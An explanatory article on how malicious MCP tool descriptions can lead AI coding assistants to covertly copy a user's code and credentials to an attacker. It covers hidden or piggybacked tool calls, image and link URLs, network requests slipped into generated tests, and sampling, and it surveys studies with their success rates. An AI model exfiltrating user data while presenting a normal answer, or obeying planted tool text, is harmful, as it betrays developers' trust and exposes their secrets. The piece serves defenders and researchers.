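# Covert copying of users' code by AI coding assistants under instructions from malicious tools

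## How a coding assistant handles a user's code and a tool's text

A coding assistant is a language model, together with the program around it, that reads, writes and often runs code for a developer. Claude Code, Cursor and GitHub Copilot are well-known examples, and all three accept third-party tools, such as a documentation search or a link to an issue tracker. Each tool's author supplies a description of what the tool does, which the model reads together with the developer's code. Honest tools rely on the model reading this description, but a dishonest author can add other instructions to it. A model that follows them may send the code to that author while giving the developer a normal-looking answer.

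### One request, step by step

Suppose a developer pastes a function that calculates customer discounts into an assistant and asks for unit tests, which are short programs that check whether code works correctly. The function contains a database password that a colleague typed in and forgot to remove. The developer has also installed a third-party tool that looks up documentation for testing libraries.

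The client is the program around the model, which may be an editor, a terminal program or a desktop app. It first assembles the context, which is all the text the model reads at that moment. The context consists of the system prompt (standing instructions from the product's maker), the descriptions of available tools, the earlier conversation, and the developer's message with the function inside it. According to OpenAI's *Function calling*, tool definitions go into the system message itself. Anthropic's interface also builds a special system prompt, using a template shown in *Define tools* that puts the tool definitions before the system prompt the client's maker wrote.

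The model can now answer directly or emit a tool call, which is structured output that names a tool and gives a value, called an argument, for each of the tool's parameters. Here it might call the documentation tool with the name of a testing library and a two-word query. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the model "never runs anything on its own". The client extracts the arguments and either runs the tool or sends them to whoever does. It then sends the model a new request containing the original messages, the tool call and the result. This repeats until the model's output contains no tool call. The client displays this last output as the visible answer, and the developer has the tests.

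The model writes the arguments after reading the whole context. A documentation search needs only a few words, but the same text field could hold the entire discount function, including the password, and the client would deliver it just the same. Developers can turn on a strict mode in which, according to OpenAI, every call conforms to the tool's declared format. That does not help much here, because a pasted function is a valid string. A format that allowed only a fixed list of values would leave no room for code, but the tool's author writes the format.

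### The Model Context Protocol and its tool descriptions

Many third-party tools reach assistants through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for discovering and calling them. Anthropic introduced it in 2024, according to the Agentic AI Foundation. An MCP server is a program that offers one or more tools to a client. It can run on the developer's machine or on a computer that the tool's operator controls. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports that by July 2026, MCP's software development kits had passed 400 million downloads a month and Anthropic's directory listed more than 950 servers.

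The client asks the server for its list of tools and receives a definition of each. When the model later calls a tool, the client sends the tool's name and the arguments to the server, which returns a result. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the specification that covers this exchange, lists the parts of a definition as a name, a description in ordinary prose, a schema of the parameters (each of which can have its own description), and some optional fields. If the list of tools changes, the server can notify the client, which then fetches the definitions again.

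A tool's prose description can be long. By default, Claude Code cuts off a description at 4,096 characters if it loads at the start of a session and at 16,384 if it loads later, according to Anthropic's documentation. The longer limit allows well over two thousand words. Honest developers need some of that space because Anthropic advises them to explain in detail what the tool does, when the model should use it and how it behaves. A good description is therefore already full of guidance for the model, and a malicious instruction can blend in with it.

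Clients differ in when they load this text. Luca Beurer-Kellner, a security researcher at Invariant Labs, found that most clients joined all tool descriptions into a single prompt. This used more tokens (word fragments) as developers installed more tools. GitHub's *Tool search* estimates that a few dozen definitions can take up 10,000 to 20,000 tokens before any work begins. Several clients now load descriptions on demand. Cursor keeps them in a folder and at first gives the model little more than the tools' names. Katz's *Dynamic context discovery* reports that this cut total token use by 46.9% in runs that called an MCP tool. Claude Code starts a session with tool names and a block of general instructions from each server. OpenAI's *Tool search* describes adding a definition to the end of the context after the model has searched for it and found it.

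Clients adopted deferred loading mainly to save tokens and help models pick the right tool, but it also partly reduces exposure to malicious descriptions. Claude Code still loads the server's general instructions at the start, and these come from the same author as the tools. Some models and deployments do not support deferred loading, and GitHub's command-line assistant loads everything when a developer has fewer than about 30 tools, which must cover many ordinary set-ups. An author can also mark a tool for immediate loading in Claude Code, although the user can override that mark in the server's configuration.

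A model generates each token from all the text before it, so a tool's description in the context can affect the model's output even if the model never calls the tool. A system prompt shapes every answer in the same way. The description of one tool can therefore change how the model fills in the arguments of another, which researchers call shadowing. This complicates any investigation because the record of tool calls may show only trusted tools.

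Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) states that a server should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers, and that the full history stays with the client. (The specification calls this program the "host" and reserves "client" for the connector inside it.) This rule prevents a server from fetching the conversation, but the model can still copy part of it into an argument, which the client then delivers as an ordinary call. The Model Context Protocol overview requires the user's explicit consent before the client exposes user data to a server, and it classes descriptions of tool behaviour as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. It also states that the protocol itself cannot enforce these principles, which leaves enforcement to each client's maker.

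### Why models do not reliably separate instructions from data

Prompt injection is text from an untrusted source that a model follows as if it were an instruction from its user. The name recalls SQL injection, an older attack in which a visitor types a database command into a web form and the database executes it. Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the visitor's input separately, so that the database engine never treats the input as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argued that language models have no equivalent protection because they only predict the next token from the text so far, with no built-in distinction between instructions and data. In computer security, a "confused deputy" is a privileged program that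 an outsider tricks into acting on the outsider's behalf. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies and doubts that anyone will ever fully remove the weakness.

Developers try to mark the difference by wrapping outside text in delimiters, labeling it by role and warning the model not to obey it. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) classifies these measures as useful engineering practice, but not as a hard security boundary. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes most current methods of separation as best-effort heuristics.

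*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) reports an experiment that suggests why the labels are weak. The researchers wrapped identical passages of neutral web text in the tags that mark a system prompt, a user's message, the model's reasoning, its answer and a tool's output. They then trained simple classifiers to recognise the tag from the model's internal activity. Since the wording was the same every time, the classifiers could learn only the effect of the tag. The researchers then applied the classifiers to a short conversation about gardening. Passages of the model's own reasoning scored 85% on the measure for reasoning with correct tags, 83% with no tags, and 85% when the entire conversation was tagged as user text. The model was inferring the speaker from the style of the text and largely disregarding the label. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent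 send data out, the success rate rose with the measured role confusion, from 2% where it was lowest to 70% where it was highest.

Models do have some resistance to planted commands. In another test by Ye and colleagues, an ordinary command planted in a web page succeeded in 26% of runs on one model and at most 2% on every other. They suspect that much of this resistance comes from having memorised familiar attacks, and they cite human testers who routinely broke models with near-perfect benchmark scores. The planted commands also arrived as tool output, which models are supposed to use as information and never obey. A tool description often arrives in the system message, beside the product maker's instructions, so models are probably more likely to obey a command placed there.

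A model converts every token, whatever its origin, into a vector (a list of numbers) in one common space. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proves that perfect prevention of prompt injection is impossible in such a model unless something enforces a separation between control and data. The proof does not establish how often attacks succeed, and it leaves room for safeguards outside the model, such as a client that refuses to send a suspicious argument.

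### Who sees what

The chance of noticing a theft depends on who can see the stolen material on its way out. For a tool on a remote server, the position is roughly this:

| Party | Developer's code | Full tool description | Arguments of tool calls | Visible answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User | Yes, but may not know which files the model read | Often only a name or summary | Only if the client displays them in full | Yes |
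| Model | Whatever the context contains | Once the client loads it | Writes them | Writes it |
| Client | Whatever it puts in the context | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tool's operator | Only what arrives in arguments | Wrote it | Yes, for its own tools | No |
| Network administrator | Not in encrypted traffic | Not in encrypted traffic | Destination, time and volume; content only after decryption | Not in encrypted traffic |

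Besides the model, only the client handles all four, so it is the natural place for a check. The Model Context Protocol specification recommends that clients show users a tool's inputs before calling the server, to prevent malicious or accidental exfiltration (the unauthorised transfer of data to an outside party). Clients are not required to do this, however, and a developer who approves dozens of calls a day may not read each one.

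What the administrator can see also depends on where a tool runs. A call to a server on the developer's own machine crosses no network, so the administrator can see only the server's later traffic. Model providers run some tools themselves. When Anthropic runs a web search or fetches a page for the model, the traffic leaves from Anthropic's servers and never passes through the network of the developer's employer.

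### Tool poisoning and the attacker's position

On 1 April 2025, Invariant Labs named this form of prompt injection a "tool poisoning attack". Its *MCP Security Notification* (2025) defines the attack as malicious instructions inside MCP tool descriptions that are "invisible to users but visible to AI models", and reports a successful test on Cursor. The term now also covers instructions in a tool's other metadata, such as parameter descriptions. Whether users can see the instructions depends more on the client than on the attack. A client that displayed every description in full would give an attentive user a chance to spot the instructions, but the model would still read them.

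In this scenario, the attacker writes a tool that the user installs. The attacker chooses the tool's name, description and parameters, decides what results it returns, and can read every argument the model passes to it. The attacker does not control the model or the client, and cannot edit the system prompt or the user's message. The attacker can see the code only if the model sends it, so the attack depends on persuading the model to do so.

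According to Beurer-Kellner, a tool need not be malicious when a user installs it. Its developer can publish something useful, wait for people to adopt it, and change the description weeks later. Invariant Labs calls this a "rug pull" and compares it with malicious updates to packages on the Python Package Index, a public library of reusable code. A user who inspected the tool carefully on the first day has no protection against the later version unless the client checks for changes. Tools can also arrive with somebody else's project, because a code repository can include a list of MCP servers. Claude Code requires the user to approve these servers before it uses them, and Anthropic tells users to verify that they trust each server before connecting it.

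A malicious server that runs on the developer's own machine can usually open the developer's files directly, like any other program, so it may not need the model to send them. Such a server is ordinary malware. Tool poisoning matters most when the server is remote and receives only the arguments passed to it, or when a sandbox keeps a local server from reading the files.

What the thief gains depends on what the code contains. Credentials are the simplest case. Anyone who holds the forgotten database password can log in wherever the database accepts it until somebody changes it, and a developer who has just received a good set of tests has no reason to do so. A single file may give access to many systems. Cursor's MCP configuration file, for example, typically stores credentials for other servers or for entire workflow platforms, according to Invariant Labs. The value of proprietary code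 is harder to estimate. A competitor might want the discount rules, and an intruder might search the code for flaws to exploit in the running product, but much of it would interest nobody. A company that discovers the theft can replace a stolen password within minutes but has no way to recall a copy of its code.

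## How code could leave without a visible sign

The claim that a model can copy a user's code to an outsider "without explicit tool calls" could mean at least three things, and the evidence is in a different place in each case. The model may make a call that the client does not show to the developer. The model may send the code inside a call that the developer wanted. Or there may be no call, and the code leaves when the client loads an image or link from the answer, or when somebody runs a program that the model wrote.

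### What has to carry the code

A language model only produces text, so some other component has to move the data. In *MCP 2026 changes the rules*, Granados (2026) writes that a model without tools suggests a list of steps, which the user carries out by hand. When the model has tools, the client carries out the steps instead.

Suppose the developer pastes the discount function into an assistant that has no tools and whose client shows answers as plain text and fetches nothing. A malicious instruction that reached the model could only change its answer. The model might print the whole function with a note to the attacker, but both would stay on the developer's screen. The attacker receives nothing unless a tool runs, the client fetches something automatically, or a person or program acts on the output.

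This argument needs two qualifications. First, when a company hosts the model, the client sends the whole context to that company with every request, so the code has already left the machine, although it went to a recipient the developer chose. Second, if the client saves the output in notes or conversations and loads them into a later session, a tool in that session could receive the code.

### A call that the developer does not see

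In the simplest case, the model makes an ordinary tool call with the function's code in an argument. The client receives the full call and executes it, but the developer sees only the finished tests.

The protocols let each application decide how to display tool calls. AG-UI is a protocol between agents and the applications that display them. According to *Tool calls*, part of its draft specification, applications typically show a card that names the tool while its arguments fill in, and ask the user before running a tool with side effects, but the protocol requires neither. Model Context Protocol also prescribes no particular interface, though it recommends that clients show a clear visual indicator when a tool runs and log tool use for audits.

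Huang, Huang and Milani Fard compared seven clients in November 2025 (*Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?*, 2026). Only Cline, an extension for the VS Code editor, received their highest rating for showing arguments to the user. Cursor and Langflow, a visual builder for AI workflows, received the lowest, and Claude Desktop, Claude Code, Continue and Gemini CLI fell in between. Cline was also the only client with complete logs that users could open. Claude Desktop and Continue had partial logs, Cursor and Langflow had none, and the researchers could not determine what Claude Code and Gemini CLI recorded. The ratings are the researchers' own judgement of one version of each client, and those versions are now a year old.

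Even Cline's high rating looks generous. A longer paper from the same group, *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), reports that the approval dialogs in Cline and Claude Desktop contain every argument but make the user scroll sideways to read long values. A stolen function is a long value, so much of it would be off screen when the developer clicks "Approve". The paper adds that people who approve many calls tend to stop reading them.

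An investigator has a better chance of detecting the copying than the developer did. The client needs the complete call to execute it, so it can always save a copy, and a trace with full arguments would contain the copied function. But a log that lists only tool names would show just an expected call to the documentation tool.

### Code inside a call that the developer wanted

Now suppose the developer asks the assistant to check the current documentation of a testing library. The developer expects a call to the documentation tool and approves it. The model fills in the library's name and adds the discount function to the same text field. The developer sees no extra call, and the request goes where they expected.

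Permissions do not stop this. *DelegateGuard* (2026), which describes a permission system for agents that act with a user's authority, proves that a monitor which ignores the content and quantity of data cannot prevent leakage to a recipient that is both authorised and externally observable. Such a monitor cannot distinguish an honest documentation query from one that contains the user's function, because both use the same tool with the same permission. It must therefore allow both or block both. Permissions remain useful against unauthorised destinations, but a check on an approved tool has to examine what the arguments contain and how much data they carry.

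Content checks have a different problem, because some honest tools, such as remote formatters, need to receive code. A useful check has to consider the tool's purpose, since an argument that is normal for a formatter may be suspicious for a documentation search. If the formatter's operator keeps a copy of the code, the client's records will look the same as they would with an honest operator, and the attacker did not need to inject anything. Strings that look meaningless are not a reliable warning sign either, because the Model Context Protocol advises tool authors to use opaque identifiers, for example for a shopping basket, which the model copies from one call to the next.

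A company that wants to inspect arguments on the network has to decrypt the traffic and read the body of each request. The July 2026 version of the protocol lets a tool's author mark a parameter so that the client copies its value into a header of the web request, where a proxy can read it without parsing the body. But a malicious author would leave the parameter carrying the code unmarked. Honest authors who follow the specification also leave passwords and other sensitive values unmarked.

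### Code that leaves without a tool call

Many clients display answers as formatted text with images and links. Each image is specified by a web address, and a client that loads images automatically sends a request to that address. The model can include part of its context in the address, so the request can deliver that text to whoever runs the server. Security researchers have demonstrated this on released products. Some assistants also automatically fetch a preview of any link mentioned in a conversation. *Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) studied these previews as a way for malicious instructions to get in, but a preview request to an address the model wrote could also carry data out.

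If the client does not fetch a link itself, the data in the link's address is sent only when the user clicks. Huang and colleagues tested whether a poisoned tool could make each client produce a link with harmless display text and an account number in its address. Cursor produced the link and did not show the user its destination. Continue also produced it but showed the real address when the user hovered over the link. The researchers classed Claude Code and Gemini CLI as safe because their text-only terminals did not produce such links. Browsers and servers usually limit the length of an address, so this method suits a password or a short function much better than a whole codebase.

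The model can also write a program that transmits data later. The unit tests for the discount function might include a network request that has nothing to do with testing. Displaying the tests sends nothing, but the request goes out when the developer or an automated build system runs them, perhaps days later and on another machine. Coding assistants often run tests themselves through a command tool. The trace then includes a tool call, but may show only the short command that started the tests, not the request they made.

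When code leaves through an image, a link or a generated program, the evidence is often in the answer itself, where a developer could in principle find it. Formatting may hide an address in the answer, so a defender needs the raw text. When code leaves through a hidden tool call, the answer is clean and the evidence is in the trace.

Code could also leave over older MCP connections through a feature called sampling. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, sampling lets a server ask the client for output from the model. The reply goes back to the server without the model having to call a tool. If the client included the developer's conversation in the context for that request, the reply could repeat parts of it. Model Context Protocol (2026) deprecated sampling in its July 2026 list of changes but kept it in the specification for now. According to the documentation of the protocol's Python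 kit, sessions under the new version have no channel for such requests, but sessions that negotiated the November 2025 version or an earlier one still do. The route is therefore closed only when both the client and the server use the new version.

### Tools that read the files themselves

All of these routes rely on the model to copy the code, whereas a malicious program on the developer's own machine may be able to open the files itself. *ContextLeak* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that a tool that inherits the assistant's file access may directly read the assistant's stored memory, document collection and list of installed tools, because these usually sit in files or databases. But the tool typically sees the current prompt and conversation only if the model passes them as arguments.

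If the discount function is also in a project file, a malicious local program can take it from there. The client's trace may show a harmless call with a two-word query. The evidence is in the operating system's records of which process opened the file and which connected to the network. If the function exists only in the chat, the attacker usually needs the model to copy it, and strict file permissions do not prevent that. In *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, Zhang and Pei (2026) built a model trained to steal data. Such a model is a different threat because the attacker controls the model as well.

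For the discount function, the routes compare as follows, with CODE standing for its text, including the forgotten password:

| Route | What carries CODE | What the developer sees | Where a defender could record it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undisplayed tool call | An argument of a call to the attacker's tool | The finished tests, perhaps with a short notice that a tool ran | The client's trace, if it keeps full arguments |
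| Call the developer wanted | The text field that also holds the honest query | An expected call, often with long values cut off | The client's trace, or a company proxy that decrypts and reads request bodies |
| Automatic image or link preview | The address that the client fetches | An image, a broken image or a preview | The raw answer, the client's web requests, or the proxy |
| Link that the developer clicks | The address behind the display text | Ordinary link text, and in some clients the address on hovering | The raw answer, browser history or the proxy |
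| Program the model wrote | A network request made when the program runs | Tests that pass, with the request somewhere in their code | Code review, and process and network logs on the machine that runs the tests |
| Model output requested by the server | The reply to the server, if the client supplied CODE as context | Depends on the client | The client's record of messages to and from the server |
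| Tool that opens the file itself | The tool's own network connection | A normal result from the tool | File-access, process and network logs on the developer's machine |

A defender who collects only the client's trace covers the routes in the first two rows reasonably well and the others poorly. Network logs cover more of the routes, but encryption usually hides the content, and the developer expects the destination in the second row.

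### Conditions for a leak through a tool's arguments

According to Jia and colleagues, a malicious tool can steal context only if three conditions hold. The model must select the tool, the model must pass the context to it as arguments, and the tool's program must transmit those arguments to the attacker. Removing any of these conditions stops this route. For example, a tool that the model never calls receives no arguments, and a tool that receives a two-word query can pass on only those two words. A tool that runs locally without network access can receive the user's code but cannot send it anywhere.

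When the attacker runs the remote server, the last condition is already met, because any code in the call reaches the attacker. The defender then has to prevent the assistant either from selecting the tool or from copying the code into the call. Earlier attacks mostly dealt with getting a tool selected and transmitting whatever it received. Jia and colleagues concentrated on the copying and found that, in their tests, a tool's name and description were usually enough to cause it. Because the descriptions did not depend on overt commands, searching for suspicious phrases is a weak defence.

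Xie, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Red-Teaming Coding Agents from a Tool-Invocation Perspective*, give a finer list for an attack they named ToolLeak. They write the movement of data as

*C* → *args* → *t*(*args*)

where *C* is confidential material in the context, *args* are the arguments the model writes, and *t* is the attacker's tool, which runs on them. In their attack *C* was the product maker's hidden instructions, and the attackers extracted it from their own copy of the assistant. The discount function can take its place in the same chain:

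| Necessary condition | In the discount example | What would remove it |
|---|---|---|
| The confidential material is in the context | The developer pasted the function | Keeping the code out of sessions that use untrusted tools |
| The attacker's tool is connected and shapes the call | The tool's author wrote its description and parameters | Refusing unreviewed tools, or keeping their descriptions from the model |
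| A required field can hold useful text | The search query accepts any string | A short list of permitted values that the client enforces |
| The attacker can observe the arguments | The author runs the server | Running the tool locally without network access |
| Nothing reliably blocks or redacts the material | The client forwards the query unchanged | A client that detects copied code and refuses to send it |

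Each condition is necessary, so a defender can block this route by completely removing any one of them. A filter that catches most copied functions still lets the rest through. Even complete removal would leave other routes open, such as the automatic loading of an image, which needs neither a tool call nor a text field.

The ToolLeak attack relied on a field that the model had to fill in before it could call the tool. Other attacks could use an optional field, since a model may fill that in too and the server would still read it. Making a dangerous field optional therefore gives a client little protection. The client has to remove the field or restrict what it accepts.

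Code could also leave through shadowing, in which one tool's description changes the arguments the model passes to another tool. For example, the description might cause the model to include a function from the user's code in a call to a trusted email tool. This benefits the attacker only if the call sends the function somewhere the attacker can read it, such as the attacker's own email address. A client that restricted email to a fixed list of recipients would prevent this without having to find the malicious description.

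### The confused deputy

Security researchers now apply the phrase "confused deputy" to language models, but it comes from an accident with a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the computer can run. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* described the accident in 1988, about eleven years after it happened at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

The compiler saved statistics on its own use in a system directory, where its operators had given it special permission to write. It also wrote debugging output to any file the user named. The company's billing records were in the same system directory. A user who had learned the billing file's name gave it to the compiler as the place for debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write in that directory, and the debugging output destroyed the billing records.

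Hardy traced the accident to the compiler's two sources of authority: the user's, for writing the debugging output, and its operators', for writing the statistics. The compiler had no way to indicate which one it was using. Checking file names would not have solved the problem, because users had good reasons to write to other directories, some had legitimate access to the system directory, and the billing file was not the only sensitive file there. The rules for opening files grew more complicated with each repair, until they contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

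His solution was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and grants permission to use it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the debugging file, and the compiler would hold a separate one for the statistics. A user with no right to write to the billing file would have no capability for it to give, so knowing the file's name would not be enough to make the compiler write to it.

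A coding assistant is in a similar position. It has the developer's permission to read the code and call the documentation tool, while the tool's author may supply documentation but has no right to the code. When the author's text causes the model to put the function into a query, the assistant uses the developer's authority for the author's purpose. Lan and colleagues observe that the confusion differs somewhat from the older cases, in which it was unclear whom the program was serving. An agent cannot reliably tell what its user intended, because the attacker's instructions arrive mixed with material the user asked it to process.

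Some researchers use the term more narrowly. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) reserves it for cases in which the user who gives the command lacks permission for a resource but the agent has it, as when an employee asks an assistant for everyone's salaries. Under that definition, the theft of the discount function does not count, because the developer is allowed to read the function, even though the tool's author is not. Hardy's explanation still applies because it concerns a program that mixes two parties' authority.

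In the Tymshare accident, the operating system allowed the write, so a log of refused requests would have been empty. An assistant's log could look just as clean, because reading the function and calling the tool are both permitted. To detect the theft, a defender needs to know where the text in an argument came from and which request it was meant to serve, and most access logs record neither. Capabilities would help restrict which tools can receive calls, but they would not determine what an approved tool may receive in a free-text field. *DelegateGuard* identifies this gap and proposes combining permissions with content monitoring and declassification, meaning an explicit decision to release particular data.

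### The confinement problem

In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) considered a customer who gives confidential data to a service, which is a program written by someone else. Even if the customer can prevent the service from reading anything else, it might do its job badly, or do it well and also send the data to its owner. Bad work produces wrong results, but Lampson wrote that the customer will usually have no evidence of a leak. A developer whose new tests all pass is in the same position, because passing tests don't show whether the code was also sent elsewhere.

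Lampson sorted the ways a service can leak data into three groups. Storage channels are places where the service can write and its owner can later read, such as a file. Legitimate channels are messages that the service has good reason to send, such as a bill, whose figures might encode some of the data. Covert channels were never meant to carry information. For example, a service can vary how heavily it uses the computer while another program measures the slowdown. In a coding assistant, a saved note that a later session loads is a storage channel, the arguments of a tool call the user wants are a legitimate channel, and the number and timing of calls could serve as a covert channel.

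The simplest way to confine a program is to let it keep no memory between uses and call no other program. An assistant with no tools, no automatic fetching and nobody to run its output comes close to this. Lampson considered total isolation impractical and proposed a weaker rule, under which a confined program may call another if the customer trusts it or if it is confined too. A remote documentation server run by a stranger meets neither condition. Lampson also proposed that the customer determine everything the service puts into its legitimate and covert channels. For the documentation tool, the client could offer the developer a list of the project's libraries and send only the chosen name. This would prevent the query from carrying stolen code, but the developer would lose the flexible searches that make the tool useful.

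Lampson doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel through which even a moderately complex system can leak data. A coding assistant that can run commands has many such channels, so finding no sign of copying in one place is weak evidence that no code left. The client's trace, the assistant's raw answers, the files it wrote and the network logs each cover routes that the others miss.

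Lampson suggested limiting how much a channel can carry when blocking it completely is impractical. A field with *n* permitted values carries at most log₂ *n* bits per call, so a field with eight values carries at most three. A 600-character function, stored at eight bits per character, is 4,800 bits and would need 1,600 such calls, or somewhat fewer with compression. A developer or a simple counter should detect that many calls. A random 12-character password contains only about 79 bits and would need just 27 calls. Restricting fields therefore protects the discount rules much better than the database password, which the developer should remove before pasting the function anywhere.

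## Experiments on whether tool descriptions make models hand over context

Two of the conditions for theft through a tool's arguments depend on the model, which has to select the attacker's tool and copy the code into the call. Researchers test this by giving a model an ordinary request and a set of tools, one with a malicious description, and recording the calls it makes. The attacks' reported success rates range from 0% to more than 90%, depending on the model, the description and what each study counted as a success.

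### Descriptions that misuse other tools

*MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a poisoned tool description could make a model misuse its other tools. The researchers collected 353 real tools from 45 live MCP servers, wrote 1,348 test cases with the help of language models, and checked the cases by hand. Each case paired an ordinary request with a poisoned tool. The researchers put the poisoned tool's description in the system prompt, alongside the server's real tools, and recorded which tools the model tried to call and with what arguments.

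An attack succeeded if the model called a legitimate tool to carry out the planted instruction, and the poisoned tool itself never ran. For example, when a user asked for a new file, the model might first read the user's private SSH key (a credential for logging in to other computers) because an unrelated tool's description contained an instruction to do so.

Across 20 model settings, the attacks succeeded in 36.5% of cases on average. OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini was the most susceptible, at 72.8%, and Qwen3-14B with its reasoning turned off was the least, at 5.1%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused most often, but in less than 3% of cases. When an attack failed, it was usually because the model ignored the malicious instruction and did what the user had asked. This protects the user on that occasion, but the user does not learn that a malicious tool is installed, and the attack can still succeed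 on the next request.

The most effective design, which succeeded in 46.7% of cases on average, kept the user's intended tool call but changed one of its arguments, such as the recipient of an email. The two designs that made the model call a different tool succeeded in 36.7% and 26.7% of cases. Stock phrases that claim priority over other instructions added only two to three percentage points, and one version sharply reduced success against Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A description without such phrases can therefore be almost as dangerous as one with them.

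The scoring is a poor measure of code theft. Wang and colleagues counted an attack as successful when the model read the SSH key, even though the key had not yet been sent anywhere. They were looking for the stealthier misuse of trusted tools, so they counted calls to the poisoned tool itself as failures, and these made up 18.9% of all failures. But calling the attacker's tool is the most direct way to send the attacker the discount function, provided that the model copies the function into the call. The average success rate of 36.5% could therefore be higher or lower than the rate of actual theft.

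Hao and Tan (2026), in *MCP Pitfall Lab*, used a stricter test, counting an attack as successful only if the trace linked the planted material to an unauthorised action or to protected data reaching an attacker's destination. They completed 2,579 runs with four older OpenAI models on email, document and cryptocurrency tasks. Tool poisoning succeeded in 22.6% of the runs that used it, and all types of attack together succeeded in 31.9%. Poisoning attacks that combined several cues or steps succeeded less often than simple ones (16.8% against 28.3%), probably because each extra step gave the model another chance to deviate from what the attacker intended.

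Tool poisoning succeeded against GPT-4o-mini in 61.8% of cases in MCPTox and in 25.0% of runs in MCP Pitfall Lab. The two studies used different tasks, tool descriptions and scoring, and it is unclear how much of the gap comes from each.

### Text that models guard in conversation but not in tool calls

Xie and colleagues used their ToolLeak attack to try to extract the system prompts of the coding assistants Cursor, Claude Code, Copilot, Windsurf, Cline and Trae. Companies train models to refuse requests for system prompts, so trying to extract them is a good test of whether a model protects text as well in a tool call as in conversation.

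In the first experiment, the researchers simulated the six assistants by giving five models leaked copies of the assistants' system prompts. They then compared a malicious tool that had a required field with nine methods that ask for the prompt in conversation. They scored the extracted text on how close its meaning was to the leaked prompt, with 1 being identical. The text that reached the tool averaged between 0.89 and 0.96 for each assistant, while no conversational method averaged above 0.70 for any of them.

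The tool often received the substance of the system prompt but not its exact wording. The edit distance between the tool's copy and the original, where 0 means identical, ranged from 0.38 for the simulated Cursor to 0.65 for the simulated Claude Code, where the best conversational method did almost as well. Inexact wording matters little for a system prompt, but a loose paraphrase of source code might lose the password, though it would still reveal how the discount rules work.

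The second experiment tested the real products in 25 combinations of assistant and model. The researchers did not have the true system prompts, so they pooled the sentences that any method had extracted and calculated what share of the pool each method had recovered. They tried each method ten times and kept its best result. The malicious tool recovered the largest share in 18 of the 25, and in many of them it recovered the whole pool.

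A score of 100% here means only that no other method found a sentence that the tool had missed. The researchers also read the outputs and found recognisable role descriptions, tool definitions and safety rules. Keeping the best of ten attempts is reasonable for a system prompt, because an attacker can work on a private copy of the assistant and needs to succeed only once. Doing the same for a user's code would overstate the danger, because the attacker can obtain that code only from the calls the user's assistant makes.

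Xie and colleagues call the difference between conversation and tool calls a "mode gap". They explain it by saying that safety training consists largely of conversations in which somebody asks for hidden instructions and the model declines. When the model fills in a tool's argument, nobody has asked for hidden instructions, and the model looks through its context for something that fits. The researchers inferred this from the models' behaviour and did not examine how the companies had trained them.

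The seven exceptions show that the gap is not inherent to language models. In five combinations, four of which used GPT-5, no method recovered anything. In the other two, both with Gemini 2.5 Pro, conversational methods worked better than the tool. In Copilot, the best conversational method recovered 87% of the pool, while the tool recovered 13%. Xie and colleagues attribute this to stricter filtering of Gemini's tool calls. GPT-5 was not reliably safe, because in Cline the tool was the only method that extracted anything from it.

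Pasted code is probably no harder to extract than a system prompt. Companies have a reason to train models to keep system prompts secret, but a coding assistant has to put the user's code into tool calls to edit files and run programs. Xie and colleagues did not test this, and their leakage results all come from models released in 2025.

### Copying the user's own words

ContextLeak, published by Jia and colleagues in August 2026, came closer to testing the theft of a user's material. The researchers simulated 200 users, each with a request, an invented conversation history, three to five harmless tools and one malicious tool. The requests covered ten everyday areas, including email, travel, music and the weather. The main experiment used Qwen-3-8B, a small model that anyone can download. The researchers measured how often the model selected the malicious tool and, when it did, how closely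 the argument it passed to the tool matched the user's text.

For the second measurement, they used an edit-distance score:

EDS(*A*, *C*) = 1 − Lev(*A*, *C*) / max(|*A*|, |*C*|)

*A* is the argument the model wrote, *C* is the confidential text, and |*A*| and |*C*| are their lengths in tokens. Lev(*A*, *C*) is the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-token insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other. A perfect copy scores 1. If the discount function is 200 tokens long and the model copies it with ten tokens changed, the score is 1 − 10/200 = 0.95.

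The score measures how exact a copy is, which can differ greatly from how much harm it does. If the model sends only the forgotten password, which takes up five of the function's 200 tokens, the score is 0.025, although the thief can now open the database. If the model sends the entire function followed by 200 tokens of other text, the score is only 0.5, although the whole function has leaked.

When the target was the user's request, the model selected the malicious tool in 92% of cases, and the average score in those cases was 0.99. When the target was the conversation history, the figures were 89% and 0.85. When the target was the names of the user's other tools, the model selected the malicious tool in 86% of cases and revealed 65% of the names on average, which could help an attacker choose what to target next.

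The results were fairly similar under other conditions. With three further groups of 100 users, drawn from other subject areas, another dataset or both, the model selected the tool in 82% to 87% of cases and still copied requests almost word for word. Six other models, including GPT-4.1, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1, selected it in 60% to 82% of cases, with average scores of at least 0.91. Getting a model to select the tool was therefore the harder step for the attacker, since models that selected it nearly always handed over the request.

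Testing with everyday requests may make this copying look easier than it would be with code. A question about the weather is usually only a sentence or two, and an honest tool might reasonably receive all of it. One of the older attacks adapted for comparison got the model to select its tool in only 14% of cases, but even then the average score was 0.84. A documentation search has no obvious use for a long function, so a model has less reason to include one. Jia and colleagues found that the length of a request made little difference, but they tested this on the same everyday requests.

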